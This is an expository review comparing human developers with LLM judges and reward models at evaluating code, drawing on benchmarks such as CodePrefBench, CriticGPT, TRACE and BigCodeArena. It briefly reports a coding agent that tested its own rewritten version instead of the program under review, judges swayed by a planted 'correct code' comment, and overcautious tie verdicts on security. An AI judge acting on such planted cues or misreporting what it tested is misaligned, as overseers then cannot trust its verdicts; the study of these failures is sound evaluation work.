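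Developers also accepted changes that didn't help. Of 30 merged changes that Qi and colleagues tested more thoroughly, 18 delivered the expected improvement, three fell short of their claims, and nine had no significant benefit or made the code slower. In another merged change in the dataset, an agent tried to save the results of an audio calculation so that the program wouldn't repeat it. The code never stored the results it was looking for, so it repeated the calculation every time. The project's owner merged the change four minutes after opening it.

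Few reviewers insist on evidence. Qi and colleagues found a request for a measurement in only 3% of the rejection discussions they examined, and changes with a measurement were no more likely to be merged. Peng and colleagues found that about half of the pull requests describing performance testing or reasoning gave no performance figure. A merge is therefore weak evidence that the maintainer compared the new code's speed with the old code's.

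### Mistake or deliberate trade?

Developers who chose the slower program in CodePrefBench more likely misjudged its speed than gave up speed on purpose, assuming they knew they were judging speed and not overall quality. The models' results fit this explanation. The ten larger models, which were instructed to judge efficiency, chose the slower program in about 65 to 79 pairs, compared with 70 for the developers. If the developers had often given up speed on purpose, as well as making ordinary mistakes, we might expect them to have chosen slower code more often than the models did. This comparison can't rule out deliberate choices of slower code, because the developers may have been better at recognising speed and then ignored it in some pairs.

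Some of the 70 choices may also have been right for a different input, especially in pairs like the two repeat-checkers.

Developers more often choose slower code deliberately when they are asked which code they would use. Some experts in Mokhova and colleagues' study preferred the more complex program even though they knew it was more complex. Choosing simpler but slower code is sensible if a program sorts a list of 20 items once a day, since nobody would notice the lost time. The same choice would be a serious mistake for a list of a million items, and a preference label records neither the size of the list nor whether the developer thought about it.

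## Who judges correctness better, and how reliable are model judges?

In 2024, correctness was the one checkable property on which developers beat every model, scoring 84.9% while the best model scored 68.9%. Developers have very probably lost that lead, at least on short programs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six current models on short programs, many from the same two exercise collections as CodePrefBench, and the models accepted only about 1% of the buggy ones. No developers took part, so the comparison with people is indirect. Model judges still make some odd mistakes, such as rejecting correct code for a fault it doesn't have.

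### Why did developers lead in 2024?

Some of the developers could apparently run the programs, which the models could only read, and one pair shows how much this can help. The task was to extend a string into the shortest possible palindrome, a text that reads the same backwards. These are simplified versions of the two programs:

```python
# Program A: correct
def shortest_palindrome(s):
    if s == s[::-1]:
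        return s
    for i in range(len(s)):
        if s[i:] == s[i:][::-1]:
            return s + s[:i][::-1]

# Program B: the same, except that it searches in the other direction
#   for i in range(len(s) - 1, -1, -1):
```

Both programs look for an ending of the string that is a palindrome, then append the letters before it in reverse order. Given "xnoon", Program A tries "xnoon", then "noon", and returns "xnoonx". Program B starts with the last letter, "n". A single letter is always a palindrome, so it stops and returns "xnoonoonx", which is a palindrome but three letters too long. Running both programs reveals the fault only on some inputs. It is obvious with "xnoon", but with "cat" both return "catac".

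The developers chose Program A. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V2.5 chose B, and each justified its choice with a fault that A doesn't have. Claude claimed that A might miss the longest palindromic ending because it searches from the beginning of the string, but that search order makes A find the longest ending first. DeepSeek claimed that A would crash when `i` is 0. But `s[0:]` is the whole string, and if that were a palindrome, the program would already have returned it two lines earlier. Liu and colleagues often found that a model focused on one fragment of the code and overlooked another part that made it safe.

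People made a different kind of mistake. In the pair about counting lower-case letters, all three developers missed the word "lower-case", which all the models shown noticed. Running the programs might not have helped the developers. A program that ignores case gives the right count on a text with no capital letters, and a developer who has misread the instruction may accept a wrong count as correct.

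Liu and colleagues didn't compare developers who ran the code with developers who only read it, so we don't know how much of the lead came from running it. Some of it probably came from careful reading. *DevBench* (2026) compared human scores for 450 pieces of model-written code with scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which couldn't run the code. The scores differed widely for 50 of the pieces. In 19 of these, Gemini gave a high score to plausible code with a subtle error, such as an off-by-one boundary. The human annotators had spotted these errors from the surrounding code.

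### Did it matter who wrote the programs?

In CodePrefBench's correctness pairs, the human-written program was always the right one, so a judge that favoured model-written code would have lost points.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) measures this kind of preference with a "bias coefficient". It scores the judge's verdict and the test result for each program as 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, then averages the verdict minus the test result over all programs. If a judge approves 80 of 100 programs and only 70 pass their tests, the coefficient is +0.10. A judge with a coefficient of zero can still be inaccurate, because wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel out.

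According to Farrag, that research found that model judges underestimate the correctness of human-written code in Java and Python. This would have lowered the models' scores on CodePrefBench, though nobody has measured by how much.

There is less evidence that judges favour their *own* code in particular. When Liu and colleagues made training data for their judges, one model wrote programs and another decided which ones were good enough to leave alone:

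| Model that wrote the programs | Model that judged them | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | 17.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B | 27.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-70B | 21.6% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the higher rates in the last two rows to models favouring their own code. But the small model may overlook faults in any code, and the large model's programs probably needed fewer repairs. To separate these explanations, the small model would also have to judge the large model's programs.

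Outside code, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared list, so writing style couldn't reveal their source. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made the selection. Judges scored a selection higher when it was labeled as their own and lower when it was labeled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. CodePrefBench's prompt didn't name the programs' authors, so any bias there must have come from the code itself.

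A benchmark can keep differences in authorship from misleading the judge by taking both programs from the same model. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with programming-contest problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still judged poorly, scoring 58.3% on these pairs, compared with 65.8% on CodePrefBench's correctness pairs. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the contest problems were harder.

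### Do models find bugs that paid reviewers miss?

OpenAI had evidence of this a few months before CodePrefBench appeared. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model, to write critiques of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers, then models and other contractors reviewed the altered code. The contractors typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code and look things up, yet both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did.

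The contractors also compared critiques without knowing who had written them. They preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs, and 63% of the time for bugs ChatGPT had made itself. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only in the folder `/safedir`, and checked that the file's path started with that text. CriticGPT found that someone could get past the check by using a folder whose name started the same way, such as `/safedir2`.

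The two tasks reward different behaviour, which could explain why humans did better than models in CodePrefBench but worse in the CriticGPT comparison. Almost every program in the CriticGPT comparison contained a bug, so a reviewer who listed more suspected problems was more likely to include the real one. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more bugs, and they attributed the contractors' lower detection rate mainly to their shorter reviews. In CodePrefBench, one of the two programs is correct, and a judge that invents a fault in it can choose the wrong one.

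CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than the contractors did. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms, but they still made more false claims than when they worked without it.

OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that it made the answer substantially worse. Without a critique, second raters lowered the rating of "flawless" answers by this much only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. Most of the answers also did not involve code. Still, the first raters had clearly missed some serious problems.

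### How accurate are model judges now?

The biggest improvement since 2024 came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Jiang and colleagues tested 26 model judges on 5,352 pairs covering three tasks: writing code, repairing code and writing tests. The judges couldn't run code or declare a tie, and they saw each pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an average accuracy of 82.1%, while models that didn't reason at length stayed below 60%. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, beat models of up to 70 billion parameters trained specifically as judges.

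These are the results for pairs of solutions to contest problems:

| Judge | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.6% | 61.8% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.5% | 78.1% | 47.8% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 90.0% | 62.2% | 82.0% |

Jiang and colleagues sorted the pairs by how many of the strongest models judged them correctly, so the "hard" group consists of pairs on which models had already failed. The scores below 50% therefore don't mean that models are generally worse judges than a coin toss. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best current judges would probably do better.

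#### Late-2026 models on short programs

Farrag's experiment is closer to CodePrefBench. It repeats the tests in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, which found that earlier models often rejected correct code. Six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, judged programs one at a time, deciding whether each met its written requirement. Most of the programs came from HumanEval, MBPP and Java translations of HumanEval.

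To compare these verdicts with CodePrefBench scores, imagine that a judge reviews both programs in a pair separately. It earns a full point if it accepts only the correct program, half a point if it gives both the same verdict, and nothing if it accepts only the buggy one. Its average score is then

pair score = 1 − (R + A) / 2

where R is the share of correct programs it rejects and A is the share of buggy programs it accepts. A judge that rejects everything has R = 1 and A = 0, so it scores 50%, the same as a coin toss. The last column of this table applies the formula to the results for prompts that asked only for a verdict.

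| Models and labels | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted | Estimated pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, original labels | 41.9% | 11.5% | 73% |
| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | 6.8% | 89% |
| Farrag's models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 1.0% | 94% |
| Farrag's models, disputed labels also checked by hand or with new inputs | 3.7% | 1.0% | 98% |

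The labels make such a difference because many of the "correct" programs were wrong. The original study's code never ran the MBPP tests, so every program that loaded passed them. Even after Farrag checked the labels with the strongest available tests, 79 of the 424 programs still labelled correct failed on valid inputs. One was supposed to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. Given 7, it returned 6, but 6! is 720, which isn't divisible by 7. Some of the 79 failed only on extremely large or small numbers. If those count as correct, the models' rate of wrong rejections rises from 3.7% to 5.0%.

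All three estimates for Farrag's models are above the developers' 84.9%. Even GPT-6 Luna, which rejected correct programs most often (24.8% of them under the stronger tests), would score about 87% if it accepted 1% of the buggy ones. The developers' figure also combines three opinions on each pair, whereas each model gave a single verdict.

Farrag's buggy programs may have been unusually easy to catch. The reviewers mostly looked for planted defects, whereas CodePrefBench uses models' own failed attempts. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found that models missed far fewer planted bugs than real ones in the same circuit designs. Even if Farrag's models had accepted 10% of the buggy programs instead of 1%, though, the best estimate in the table would still be about 93%. It would fall to the developers' level only if the models accepted more than a quarter of the buggy programs.

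The models may also have seen the correct programs during training, because HumanEval and MBPP have been public since 2021. Kadam considers an extended version of HumanEval "likely contaminated" for this reason. Contamination probably helped Farrag's models, but it can't explain the whole improvement, because the models of 2024 judged the same solutions badly even though they could have seen them too.

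Together, these results are strong evidence that current models judge the correctness of short programs better than a panel of generalist developers. Farrag's study doesn't test this directly, because it doesn't give both groups the same pairs. It also provides little evidence about changes to large projects, where a reviewer may need to know how other parts of the system behave.

#### Mostly false alarms

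Models now wrongly reject code more often than they wrongly accept it. Mahmud tested twelve models on 114 pairs of designs in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and counted more than five false rejections for every missed bug. Farrag reports that these models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones. A judge that rejected 59% of correct designs and missed no bugs would score about 70% by the formula above.

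The wording of the request also affects how often models reject correct programs. When Farrag also asked the models to explain their verdict and fix the code, they rejected 5.9% of correct programs instead of 3.7%. They may have taken the request for a fix as a sign that the code was wrong. But when they correctly rejected a buggy program, their fix passed the available tests 93.1% of the time.

A correct verdict doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Mahmud found that some judges correctly called a design buggy, but based this on false technical claims. This may not matter for a preference label, but the false claims would mislead a developer who read the explanation.

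### Does it help if judges can run the code?

If running programs helped the developers, it should help models too, but so far the benefit has depended on what the judge runs. Farrag showed the six models the results of running each program on the examples in its instructions. This reduced false rejections by 1.5 percentage points when measured against the labels checked with stronger tests, and had no clear effect when measured against the final labels. The models could probably work out the results of most of these short examples by reading the code.

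Farrag also tested OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent running on GPT-6.2 Astra, and allowed it to run Python. It accepted none of 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of 143 labelled correct (18.2%), about twice the average rate of the six models on similar programs. Some of those 26 may have had real faults that the tests missed. But in 168 of the 171 reviews where the agent issued commands, it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and tested only that, so its tests could not show whether the original was broken.

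*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement. The judge can write and run its own tests, and can submit a verdict, a diagnosis and a short program that generates an input on which the code should fail. A separate system then checks whether the input is valid and whether the code fails on it. In the palindrome pair, a judge that claimed Program A crashes would have to produce a string that crashes it, and none exists. However, failing to find an input that breaks the code doesn't prove that the code is correct.

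Adding more models is no substitute for this kind of evidence. *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?* (Aly, Assaf and Kobti, 2026) tested a system in which one model formed an opinion of a program, another broke the opinion into claims, and a third checked the claims without running the code. The system compared two programs by how many claims about each one passed the check. It declared a tie in 78–95% of comparisons and chose the correct program 20.7% of the time, while the same models chose correctly 73.4% of the time when asked directly. In about three-quarters of comparisons, the system had asked the same questions about both programs, so the answers couldn't distinguish them.

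### What else can sway a model judge?

#### The order of the programs

Jiang and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two programs changed some judges' accuracy by as much as 14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to choose whichever came second, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), which tests judges on interactive coding tasks, estimates that sensitivity to order lowered accuracy by 8–24% for general-purpose models and 10–45% for models trained as judges. Reward models don't have this problem because they score each program separately.

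Asking the judge twice, once in each order, exposes position bias but doubles the number of model calls. Scoring the programs one at a time avoids this bias but can produce many ties. When Jiang and colleagues had models rate each program from one to five, about half of the pairs tied.

#### Comments and appearance

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, made changes to code that had no effect on what it did, then checked whether model judges changed their verdicts. They used 200 contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one wrong human-written solution to each problem. One of the changes was simply to add the comment "correct code" at the top. In Python, this had the following effect:

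| Judge | Correct programs accepted, before → after | Wrong programs rejected, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% → 92.2% | 63.1% → 51.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% → 88.1% | 63.5% → 51.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% → 82.8% | 80.7% → 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49.0% → 83.3% | 83.5% → 58.1% |

The comment made every judge more lenient towards both good and bad code. Llama's overall accuracy rose from about 66% to 71%, because it had been rejecting too many correct programs. In a preference pair, the comment would probably do the most harm if it appeared only on the wrong program.

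Comments that misdescribed the task had the opposite effect, lowering GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%. Replacing each variable name with 24 random letters usually made judges more lenient, although it would make the code harder for people to read. Adding eight unused functions also made Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient, reducing the share of wrong programs it rejected from 64% to 47%.

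Asking Gemini to write test cases before judging reduced some of these effects but lowered its accuracy on unaltered code from 71.6% to 66.8%. These judges are all old models, so the numbers don't show how easily a comment would sway a current one.

Ordinary comments can make a judge more or less accurate. Restoring them made Liu and colleagues' two judges less accurate on correctness, but both had been trained on code without comments. When the team trained the judges on code with comments, one did much worse on correctness and the other slightly better. Jiang and colleagues found that removing comments lowered average accuracy slightly, from 70.3% to 69.3%. Strong models had written those comments for difficult problems, so the comments may have explained the solution. A comment on a simple function gives a judge less useful information but can still make a mistake seem reasonable.

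#### A missing criterion

Liu and colleagues' two judges became much less accurate on security when the stated criterion was removed, and they also got worse at judging efficiency. On correctness, one improved slightly and the other got worse, which suggests that at least one of them treated "better" as "more correct" by default.

A general criterion worked nearly as well as one that named a specific property. It lowered one judge's security score from 95.2% to 92.3% and left the other's at 91.8%. Both judges had learned from examples that always included a criterion, so the unfamiliar prompt format may also have lowered their scores when it was left blank. A current general-purpose model might do better without a criterion, but including one takes almost no effort.

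#### Reluctance to choose

Some models, like the developers, avoided choosing between programs on security. By the same calculation as for the developers, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the secure program in about 91 of the 207 pairs, the vulnerable one in 3, and neither in 113. Gemma-2-27B chose neither in about 61 pairs.

Liu and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made Gemini cautious about security questions. But some of its ties were definite mistakes, such as labeling both versions of the process lookup as open to attack. The smaller Gemma-2-9B rated nearly every security pair a tie, but after training on preference pairs it scored 92–97%. Its original score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model of that size can learn to judge security.

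### Why did security look so easy?

The best models of 2024 judged CodePrefBench's security pairs nearly perfectly, but the reward models that Paul and colleagues tested in 2026 were weak on everything except functional correctness. Differences in the code and in the judges can both help explain the contrast.

CodePrefBench's security flaws were easy to recognise because each one matched a pattern that a static analyser could find. A model that has read many warnings about `os.popen` or SHA-1 can often choose correctly without following the program's logic. Llama-3-8B scored 90.3% on security, but only 49.5% on correctness, which is no better than guessing. Since such a weak judge did so well on security, the test gives little evidence of how the best judges would handle difficult flaws.

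Analysers tend to miss flaws that depend on other parts of a project or on what happens when the program runs, so CodePrefBench is unlikely to include many of them. Paul and colleagues' benchmark includes changes from real projects, where such flaws can occur.

The judges also worked differently. The models in CodePrefBench received both programs together, with a prompt specifying which quality to judge, and could explain their reasoning before choosing. A typical reward model evaluates each program separately and gives it a single score. If it was trained mainly on examples of working and broken code, its training gives it little basis for assigning a low score to a working but insecure program. According to Paul and colleagues, earlier tests of code reward models consisted entirely of pairs of working and broken programs, mostly from a few elementary Python collections, so developers could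 easily have overlooked this weakness.

Even on correctness, a reward model can do badly when the problems are hard. AceCodeRM-32B, trained on pairs of good and bad programs, averaged only 55.3% on CodeJudgeBench.

Nobody has tested the same judges on both security benchmarks, so we can't say how much each difference contributed, but training seems to matter a great deal. Paul and colleagues assembled more than 350,000 preference pairs covering the same five criteria as their benchmark, and trained reward models on them. They report that these models can judge several qualities accurately, and that learning to judge the other qualities need not make them worse at recognising correct code.

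## What do human choices capture that tests and scanners miss?

Tests and scanners only check qualities that someone has turned into a rule. A developer choosing between two programs may also care whether the code fits the file around it, whether a colleague could change it next year, or whether it solves the problem the user actually had. These judgments are the best reason to collect human labels, even though people miss flaws that tests and scanners would catch.

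### Would maintainers accept code that passes its tests?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches, even after an adjustment for noise in their decisions.

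The adjustment uses 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers, who didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch, accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches are accepted on 34% of tasks scores 50%. On this scale, the models scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests.

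The maintainers rejected some patches for style, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others for functional faults that the tests had missed, because the patch didn't fix the problem or broke something else. The tests seem to have failed valid patches less often than they passed faulty ones. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task.

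The agents had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after feedback. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rejection rate is out of date. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

These rejections are more informative than ordinary ones on GitHub because the source of each patch was hidden. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept a change that had passed automated checks, but didn't ask them to explain their answers. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 reviewers rated the AI-written change lower than the human-written one, and 21 rated it higher.

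Maintainers often don't explain their rejections either. According to *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), they gave no comment or review when closing most of the pull requests they had marked as low-quality AI work. Some said only that the code looked AI-generated, and others refused AI contributions on principle. Even a rejection with a clear reason may have little to do with how well the code works. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), the most common reasons concerned whether the fix was relevant, and faulty implementation was less common.

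### Which requirements do ordinary tests leave out?

If a user asks for a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers with a loop, a function that calls itself can pass every test without being what the user asked for. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an updated version of *Vibe Checker*, collects 30 instructions of this type, with an automatic check for each. For example, one instruction limits the length of lines, and another limits the number of branches in a function.

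They gave 31 models coding tasks with these instructions added. Each model received one score for solving the original tasks (Func) and another for following an added instruction (IF), which they combined as follows:

combined score = α × IF + (1 − α) × Func

They then looked for the α that best matched the models' ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Those ratings come from more than 800,000 votes on coding answers. For practical programming tasks, the best weight on instruction-following was 40% by one measure of correlation and 70% by another that considers only the models' order. For contest problems, correctness alone matched the ratings better than instruction-following alone.

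The best combination can't do worse than either score alone, because setting α to 0 or 1 gives just one of the scores. The size of the improvement is what matters, and Zhong and colleagues report a clear one. But each model is a single data point, and better models tend to do well on both scores. The LMArena voters also hadn't given the models these 30 instructions. The result suggests that people like models that follow instructions, but it doesn't show that voters checked line lengths.

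An earlier paper, *Evaluating and Aligning CodeLLMs on Human Preference* (2024), compared nearly 40 models on a preference benchmark of 397 tasks based on real users' questions. The results differed considerably from those of benchmarks that run code.

A machine can often check a requirement like "use a loop" once people have identified it, so human choices are most useful for finding out which requirements matter. Models can still have difficulty meeting those requirements. When they received five added instructions at once, the share of practical tasks they solved fell by about 6% on average, and the best model followed all five on only 47% of tasks.

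### What do people notice when they run the code?

The most important differences between two web pages or games may appear only on the screen. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that sends a user's request to two anonymous models, runs both programs and shows the results side by side. Users can try out the programs and edit the code before voting for one of them, a tie or "both bad". Over five months, the site collected about 14,000 conversations. The researchers kept 4,731 votes from conversations in which the user had made at least two requests and the code had run.

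BigCodeReward uses these votes to test how well model judges predict human preferences. Each judge saw the code, alone or with results such as error messages and screenshots, and chose one program or a tie. "Both bad" counted as a tie.

| Judge | Votes matched from code alone | Votes matched with results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
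| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Thirteen of the 15 judges improved when they saw the results. Qwen's agreement on diagrams rose from 56.4% to 76.5%, probably because a diagram is much easier to judge from a picture than from its code. At least some of the disagreement between judges and people therefore came from missing information rather than different tastes. Even then, the judges usually saw only a screenshot of the opening screen, while the users could click through the whole program.

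One pair from this collection shows how running a program can reveal a mistake. The task was to display Rule 30, a pattern in which each cell turns on or off depending on its own previous state and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations, and Solution A gets three of them wrong:

| Left, centre, right | Rule 30 | Solution A |
|---|---|---|
| On, off, on | Off | On |
| Off, on, off | On | Off |
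| Off, off, on | On | Off |

Rule 30 draws a growing triangle when it starts from one "on" cell. Solution A prints a single mark that moves one place to the right on each line, while Solution B applies the rule correctly. The difference is obvious when both programs run, at least to someone who knows what Rule 30 looks like.

*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) presents this pair as a success for its judging method. An ordinary model judge chose A for its simplicity, while the paper's method chose B. The paper highlights B's colours, handling of the edges and fixed-width output as advantages, but doesn't mention that A uses the wrong rule. A judge can therefore make the right choice without noticing the most important difference.

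People can also miss faults when they run a program. A slow algorithm may seem instant on a small example, and a page open to SQL injection looks the same as a secure one.

### How well do judges predict developers' choices?

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* introduces TRACE, a method for comparing developers' preferences with those of model judges. The paper tests 13 judges on about 500 real choices in each of three settings. Developers had chosen between two automatic completions while typing, two chatbot answers, or two edits to selected code.

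Each judge saw every pair of programs in both orders. In the paper's main result, the best judges were 6 to 18 percentage points above chance, but this counts only pairs on which the judge picked the same program both times. The table also gives those judges' results on all pairs, with no credit for inconsistent verdicts.

| Setting | Best judge on consistent verdicts | Agreement with users, consistent verdicts | Agreement with users, all pairs | Annotators' agreement with users |
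|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 55.6% | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1 | 67.4% | 24.4% | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Editing | Skywork Critic | 56.1% | 32.0% | 20 of 30 (67%) |

The last column compares the majority view of other human annotators with the original user's choice. In chat, the best judge seems to come close to human agreement, but its verdicts were consistent on only about 36% of the pairs (24.4 ÷ 67.4).

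The human figures are also uncertain, because they come from only 30 examples per setting. The true rate could plausibly be from 66% to 93% for completion, 52% to 83% for chat and 49% to 81% for editing. Still, the annotators disagreed with the user often enough that we shouldn't expect even a perfect judge to score 100%, because some choices depend on things that only the user knew.

The completion data include only cases in which the user accepted the second suggestion, because people may accept the first without looking at the second. This filter removes careless choices, but it also removes every case in which someone compared the two and preferred the first.

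#### Which qualities do people and judges weigh differently?

To explain the disagreements, TRACE first builds a list of criteria. A language model describes differences between the programs, and three engineers explain their own choices on sample pairs. Another model then marks which program in each pair is better on each criterion. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how much each criterion affects the choice:

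P(choose B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + …))

Each s is 1 if B is better on that criterion, −1 if A is better and 0 if they are equal. Each β is the weight of a criterion. The larger a positive weight is, the more being better on that criterion raises a program's chance of being chosen. TRACE estimates one set of weights from the developers' choices and another from each judge's choices, then compares them.

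In code completion, for example, GPT-5's weight for "functional and logical alignment" (whether the code does what it should) was 0.574 higher than the developers'. This multiplies the odds of choosing the program that does better on that criterion by about 1.8 (e^0.574). If developers would choose that program 60% of the time, GPT-5 would choose it about 73% of the time. GPT-5's weight for "explicitness and clarity" was 0.5 lower, which would turn a 60% preference into about 48%.

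When the researchers combined the judges' results, they found that judges and developers differed significantly on eight criteria across the three settings. In completion and editing, the judges gave less weight to clarity than developers did. In chat, they gave more weight to explanations of the code and less to details specific to the user's problem.

The paper also lists 35 significant differences between individual judges and developers. None involves the criteria for efficiency or those specifically about robustness and error handling. People and judges may still differ on these criteria, because 500 choices may be too few to reveal a moderate difference. The chat criterion also combines efficiency with simplicity, so we can't tell from its weight which of the two mattered.

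Some of the 35 differences are probably due to chance. Comparing 13 judges on 30 criteria took 390 tests, and about 20 would appear significant at the usual 5% level even if no real differences existed. The eight combined results are stronger evidence, but every judge was compared with the same estimate of the developers' weights, so an error in that estimate could make all the judges look biased in the same direction.

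#### Can judges learn to predict votes better?

Li and colleagues tried to make a model judge agree more often with the BigCodeArena votes. On its own, Qwen2.5-VL-32B matched 60.4% of them. Always choosing the first program would have matched about 45%.

Their method prompts the judge to list criteria for the task and compare the programs on each one. It discards any comparison whose result changes when the order of the programs is reversed. It also gives the judge advice that another model generated from disagreements between the judge and human voters on a separate fifth of the data. Together, these changes raised agreement with the voters to 66.3% on the remaining 3,785 pairs.

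The advice accounts for much of this improvement, since adding it to the original judge raised agreement to 64.4%. Listing criteria didn't help by itself, and agreement fell to 55% or less when the judge scored the two programs separately on each criterion, as in earlier methods.

Part of the advice is that "humans may overlook minor inefficiencies if the solution is correct and visually appealing". This may help a judge predict votes, but it would make the judge worse at choosing faster code. The advice also isn't direct evidence of what voters overlooked, because a model inferred their reasons from their choices.

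### Can two annotators disagree and both be right?

An annotator may reasonably choose the shorter process-lookup program if they picture a private script, or the safer one if they picture a public web service. The label doesn't record which use they had in mind.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's choices but is missing from the data used to train the reward model, such as who the annotator is, what they know and which criterion they applied.

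Suppose 80% of annotators have the private script in mind and slightly prefer the short program, by one point on some scale of usefulness. The other 20% have the web service in mind and prefer the safe program. Whether the short program is better on average depends on how strongly they prefer the safe one:

| Advantage of the short program for script users | Advantage for service users | Average advantage | Votes for the short program |
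|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2 | +0.4 | 80% |
| +1 | −20 | −3.2 | 80% |

The votes are identical in both cases, although the short program is better on average in the first and much worse in the second. Collecting more votes wouldn't help, because each one records only which program the annotator preferred. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average usefulness from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. A reward model trained in the standard way instead ranks options by their average chance of winning a comparison, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count.

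Researchers can sometimes detect that annotators are using different criteria without knowing which criterion each one used. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested the models on chatbot data where some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. Differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in predicted scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. A similar test might reveal when annotators are judging code for different uses.

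Hidden context doesn't make every disagreement reasonable, since some people may choose the short program only because they didn't notice the shell.

### Who is wrong when a judge and a developer disagree?

When a judge disagrees with an oracle, we usually have good reason to think the judge is wrong. In TRACE and BigCodeReward, however, the user's choice counts as the correct answer, so a judge loses credit for noticing a flaw the user missed.

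In one code-completion example from TRACE, the user may be right about clarity and the judges about reliability. The program had to count, for each day, how many consecutive previous days had a stock price no higher than that day's. The user chose a version that set the first day's result before starting the loop, while five of the eight judges with consistent verdicts preferred one that handled every day inside the loop. The user's version states the starting case more clearly, but it seems to assume that the list contains at least one price, an assumption the other version doesn't need.

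A low agreement score therefore shows that a judge is a poor substitute for asking those users what they prefer, though the judge may still evaluate code well. To find out who was right about a particular flaw, someone still has to test the code or examine it with that flaw in mind.

### Did the voter notice the flaw?

A person may vote for the secure program because it is more readable, without noticing the security difference. Neither TRACE nor BigCodeArena can distinguish such a vote from one based on security. None of TRACE's 30 criteria is specifically about security. The closest is "explanatory and ethical awareness", with an example about hiding personal data before logging it. If the model and engineers who created the criteria didn't mention security flaws, the regression couldn't estimate how much such flaws affected people's choices. BigCodeArena's optional ratings cover correctness,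 efficiency, clarity of explanation, maintainability and visual design, but not security.

Decisions in real projects have the same limitation. Maintainers merged 73.5% of the AI-written refactoring changes studied in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026). Some merged changes triggered new warnings from the security scanner Bandit, with no visible discussion of security. The maintainers may have checked the warnings privately and found them harmless, or never seen them.

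## What does a model learn from labels that contain these errors?

The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two programs' scores into the probability that a rater prefers program A to program B. We can run it backwards to see what faulty labels teach a reward model. If a share p of the labels favours A, the difference in scores that fits them best is

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

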